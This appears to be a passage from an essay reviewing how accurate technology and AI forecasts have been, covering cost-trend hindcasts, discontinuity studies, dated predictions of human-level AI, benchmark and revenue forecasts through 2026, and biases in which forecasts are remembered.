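Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, covering 53 technologies. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size because a good or bad year tended to be followed by another like it.

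In their data, the cost of memory chips fell by about 36 per cent a year, with a K of 0.38. A forecaster who used 16 yearly changes to predict when memory would reach a given price, looking ten years ahead, would typically have been wrong by about five years. With only five yearly changes, the typical error would have been about six years. AI trends have short records by this standard. METR's faster trend in time horizons, for example, started only in 2024.

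Farmer and Lafond's test somewhat favors extrapolation. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which technologies to drop. Even for the other 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecasts made more than 11 years ahead, though the evidence for this is weak.

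Trends can also speed up. In 2013 solar modules cost 82 cents a watt, and their price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. At that rate they would have cost about 26 cents a watt in 2024, but by then Chinese manufacturers were selling them for about 10 cents.

Experts who don't extrapolate have often done worse. Farmer and Lafond mention that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that MIT's *Technology Review* had a poor record of picking breakthrough technologies. The paper suggests watching components that are already improving fast, such as computer chips, and asking what they will make affordable, which is close to what Moravec did.

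All this is good evidence for extrapolating a steady trend by a few years. But both studies tested forecasts of unit costs, and neither covered forecasts of what people would be able to do once a cost had fallen far enough.

### How often technologies jump ahead of their trends

A technology can also jump ahead of its past trend in a single step. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measured such jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a jump of 95 years.

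AI Impacts examined 38 trends chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps. Twenty had a jump to at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and 15 had one of at least a hundred years. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was over 2,000 years ahead in the speed of sending a message. Chess program ratings had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012, did not produce a jump of that size in image recognition either, although only two years of earlier competition results were available for comparison.

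Most trends are probably smoother than these. Even in this sample, only ten events produced jumps equal to a century or more of progress that clearly broke with an established trend. An average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, or a chance of about 1 per cent per decade. This estimate is rough because some records cover periods with very poor data, but it supports Christiano's view that most progress is gradual.

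The choice of curve can determine whether progress counts as a jump. Tonnage records for the Royal Navy's largest warships contain eleven jumps equal to ten or more years of expected progress if one assumes linear or exponential growth, but none if one assumes hyperbolic growth. A jump can also start a faster trend. After a new material raised the record temperature for superconductors in 1987, the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41 before. Someone extrapolating the old trend would have underestimated both the record and how fast it would rise.

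### Dated predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of 33 labelled "non-expert". Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were about as long as those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

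The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, such as from a model or from expert intuition, not whether the person was an expert, so Moravec, Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

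Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the results.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

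Experts give different dates from other people, though the groups compared are small. The difference doesn't mean the experts are more accurate. People who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it, which could produce this difference even if the work taught them nothing about when AGI will arrive.

The clustering suggests that many predictors did not calculate their dates. If people always place AI about twenty years ahead, the date they give gets a year later every year. A forecast based on a trend and a fixed threshold should change only when the evidence does. Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates stayed fairly stable, though their thresholds may be wrong.

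### Forecasts of AI test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recruited professional forecasters through the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four tests over the next four years. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared their predictions for June 2022 with the results. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the best score in 2021 was 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected it to rise to 12.7 per cent, but it rose to 50.3 per cent. They had expected AI to take until 2025 to get half the problems right.

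The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They predicted a score of 57 per cent, and the result was 68. On both tests, the result was far outside the range they had thought likely. Progress was a little faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, but slower at classifying images altered to fool the system, which tests reliability under attack.

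The size of the miss on MATH was partly luck. Google published the 50.3 per cent result on the day the forecasts came due, so the forecasters would have looked much better a day earlier. But Steinhardt had separately paid another group of forecasters, chosen for their good record, and they had given only about a one in four chance of a higher score even by 2026. He thought most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. When his group released the test, at least one person had called it pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

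Forecasters then overcorrected slightly. The median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the best score on the MATH dataset would be 76.3 per cent in June 2023, but it was 69.6 per cent (*What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*).

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, to forecast threats to humanity and related developments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025. Those questions covered topics such as bioweapons and renewable energy as well as AI.

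The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI at mathematics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent, to the gold-medal result that AI achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' figure was close to Christiano's 8 per cent.

### Right about benchmarks, wrong about revenue

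Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
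| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using ordinary computer programs) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
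| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were almost exact for two of the five benchmarks and too high for one. Some forecasters had expected a lower Cybench score because they thought companies would hesitate to publish results showing their models were good at hacking.

Forecasters underestimated revenue the most. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, since the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold, but many had expected it to double or triple, so even with the right starting figure they would have forecast at most about $19 billion. Forecasters didn't underestimate every effect of AI, as they expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did.

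Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. The two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate. Accurately forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead is therefore poor evidence that someone's date for AGI is right, since people can agree about how fast scores will rise and still disagree about what those scores mean.

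### Forecasts of progress through 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with results from the previous 18 months. Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which Todd joined in August 2025.

He had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he had forecast 23 per cent by the end of 2026, well above the average for each of the panel's groups, but AI reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

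Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which still looked about right in October. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies expected it a little too soon. What these leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took between six and eighteen. Todd's own most optimistic forecast, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment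 by now.

He thinks his errors came partly from uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Even over the 16 months from August 2025 to the end of 2026, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about fivefold, whereas one that doubles every four months grows 16-fold. A forecaster who took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale would expect about ninefold growth, a little over half of what the faster trend gives.

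He also thought about test scores on the wrong scale. When a system is improving exponentially, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, so AI can be only a few years from solving a test on which it barely scores. The same mistake may have contributed to the low forecasts for MATH in 2021.

Todd's review is somewhat weaker evidence than its number of examples suggests. FrontierMath scores, LiveCodeBench Pro scores and the time horizon all rose when companies began training reasoning models, so these surprises partly share a cause. All three measures also use tasks that software can score. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that forecasters who expected slow progress on real work may have been more accurate.

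### A claimed solution to a Millennium Prize Problem

Forecasters seem to have been most wrong about mathematical research. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. The institute's panel was more optimistic. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that its median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of success by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

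In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet verified the solution, and Todd says this could take several years. If the solution is correct, it came about 28 years earlier than the researchers' median forecast. OpenAI has also claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems, so the forecasts of AI's mathematical ability may have been much too slow even if this proof contains an error.

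One would also expect AI to beat forecasts by the most in mathematics, because a computer can often check a proof and a mathematician needs no laboratory. The forecasting error is therefore better evidence about forecasts of other work that computers can check than about forecasts of AGI.

### How closely events have followed AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario was unusual in giving month-by-month predictions that others could check. Todd, citing the AI Futures Project's own assessment from the summer of 2026, says events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. He considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

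The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI matching the best human programmers 23 months later, in March 2027. At 70 to 90 per cent of that pace, it would take 26 to 33 months, which puts the date between June 2027 and January 2028. This assumes that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, but the scenario has AI research speeding up sharply in 2027, which has yet to be tested. The forecasters also graded their own forecast, and one overall percentage doesn't show how much the parts differ. On Naam's measure of real tasks at OpenAI and Google, the scenario's forecast was more than a hundred times too high.

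### How forecast dates for AGI have moved

Forecasters have changed their dates for AGI a great deal over the past few years, mostly to earlier ones. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the forecast moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system went from several decades away in 2020 to about ten years away in 2023.

Someone who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their mind. If they expect that in a year they will think AGI by 2040 is more likely, they should think it more likely now. So when forecasts keep moving in one direction, forecasters have probably been reacting too slowly. But the revisions since 2020 may all result from the success of large language models, which surprised nearly everyone, and one big surprise is much weaker evidence of a lasting bias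 than several separate ones. Forecasts also haven't moved only toward earlier dates. In 2025 the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts to later dates, before bringing them closer again in 2026.

Some groups still expect a long wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, asked when most panel members would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms all but the best professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Someone who gave the experts' answers would put the point at which AGI becomes as likely as not after 2050, because they also see a 20 per cent chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

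These experts may repeat their earlier mistake. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But underestimating benchmark results doesn't necessarily mean they have predicted AGI too late, and the forecasters who did well in 2025 may still be wrong about 2030.

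### Forecasts and outcomes compared

The table sets some of the forecasts based on computing or population beside the more recent ones.

| Forecast | Yardstick or event | Date given | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer becomes world chess champion | Within ten years | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Von Foerster, 1960 | World population becomes infinite | November 2026 | About 8.3 billion, and growing more slowly |
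| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | By 2023 | Not reached by 2023 |
| Moravec, 1998 | A $1,000 computer matches his estimate for the brain | 2020s | Within a factor of two in January 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $4,000 computer matches his estimate for the brain | 2019 | About 250 times too slow |
| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | A score of just over 50% on MATH | June 2025 | Reached in June 2022 |
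| AI researchers, 2024 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, unverified |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI matches the best human programmers | March 2027 | Not yet due |
| Most panel members | An 80% time horizon of three hours | End of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

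The older forecasts in the table are mostly too early and the recent ones mostly too late. But most of the recent ones predict test scores or revenue a few years ahead, which is a different kind of forecast, so the table doesn't show that forecasters went from overestimating AI to underestimating it.

### What distorts the record

The forecasts people remember are unusually optimistic. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies two biases toward early dates: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972, almost all of them expected human-level machines to take at least twenty years, and many said fifty or more. Far fewer people remember that survey than remember Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years.

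Later events also affect which forecasts people remember. Few people would still discuss Moravec's calculation if computers had stopped getting cheaper in 2000. A fairer test would include every forecast made in a given year. The Hypermind contest and the Forecasting Research Institute's panels do this, but they go back only a few years.

Every dated prediction of human-level AI that has come due has failed, but this is true of anything that hasn't happened yet. By 1902, every dated prediction of powered flight that had come due had failed too. Predictions of a later date can't fail until that date comes, so the only errors we can see so far are predictions that were too early. Some forecasts haven't come due yet. Vinge's outer limit is 2030, Kurzweil's date for a machine that passes the Turing test is 2029, and Cotra originally put half of her probability after 2050. Someone who predicted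 in 1970 that human-level AI would not arrive before 2000 was right, but this doesn't show that they understood AI, since they may just have been cautious.

Benchmarks are overrepresented among forecasts because they produce a number on a known day, whereas people might argue for years about whether AI had transformed the economy. They also mostly cover tasks that software can score, and AI tends to improve fastest on those tasks. A record made up mostly of benchmark forecasts will therefore tend to make forecasters look too cautious about AI in general. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which is only partly subject to this bias, but revenue growth is still a long way from a change comparable to the industrial revolution.

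Targets also change before anyone can score the forecasts. Respondents to the 2025 survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' persuasive abilities. In April of that year, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risk categories, so the question had no answer. Cotra brought her date forward in 2022 partly because she had decided that a less capable system could be transformative. She explained the change, but a reader who compared only the two dates would think she had moved hers only because she expected faster progress.

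Older predictions are even harder to compare. A few predictors gave a date only for slightly subhuman AI or only for superintelligence, so Armstrong and Sotala had to put both kinds of prediction on the same scale. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of this problem by asking when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. But the outcome then depends on what future panel members mean by "AGI", and they may raise their standards as AI improves.
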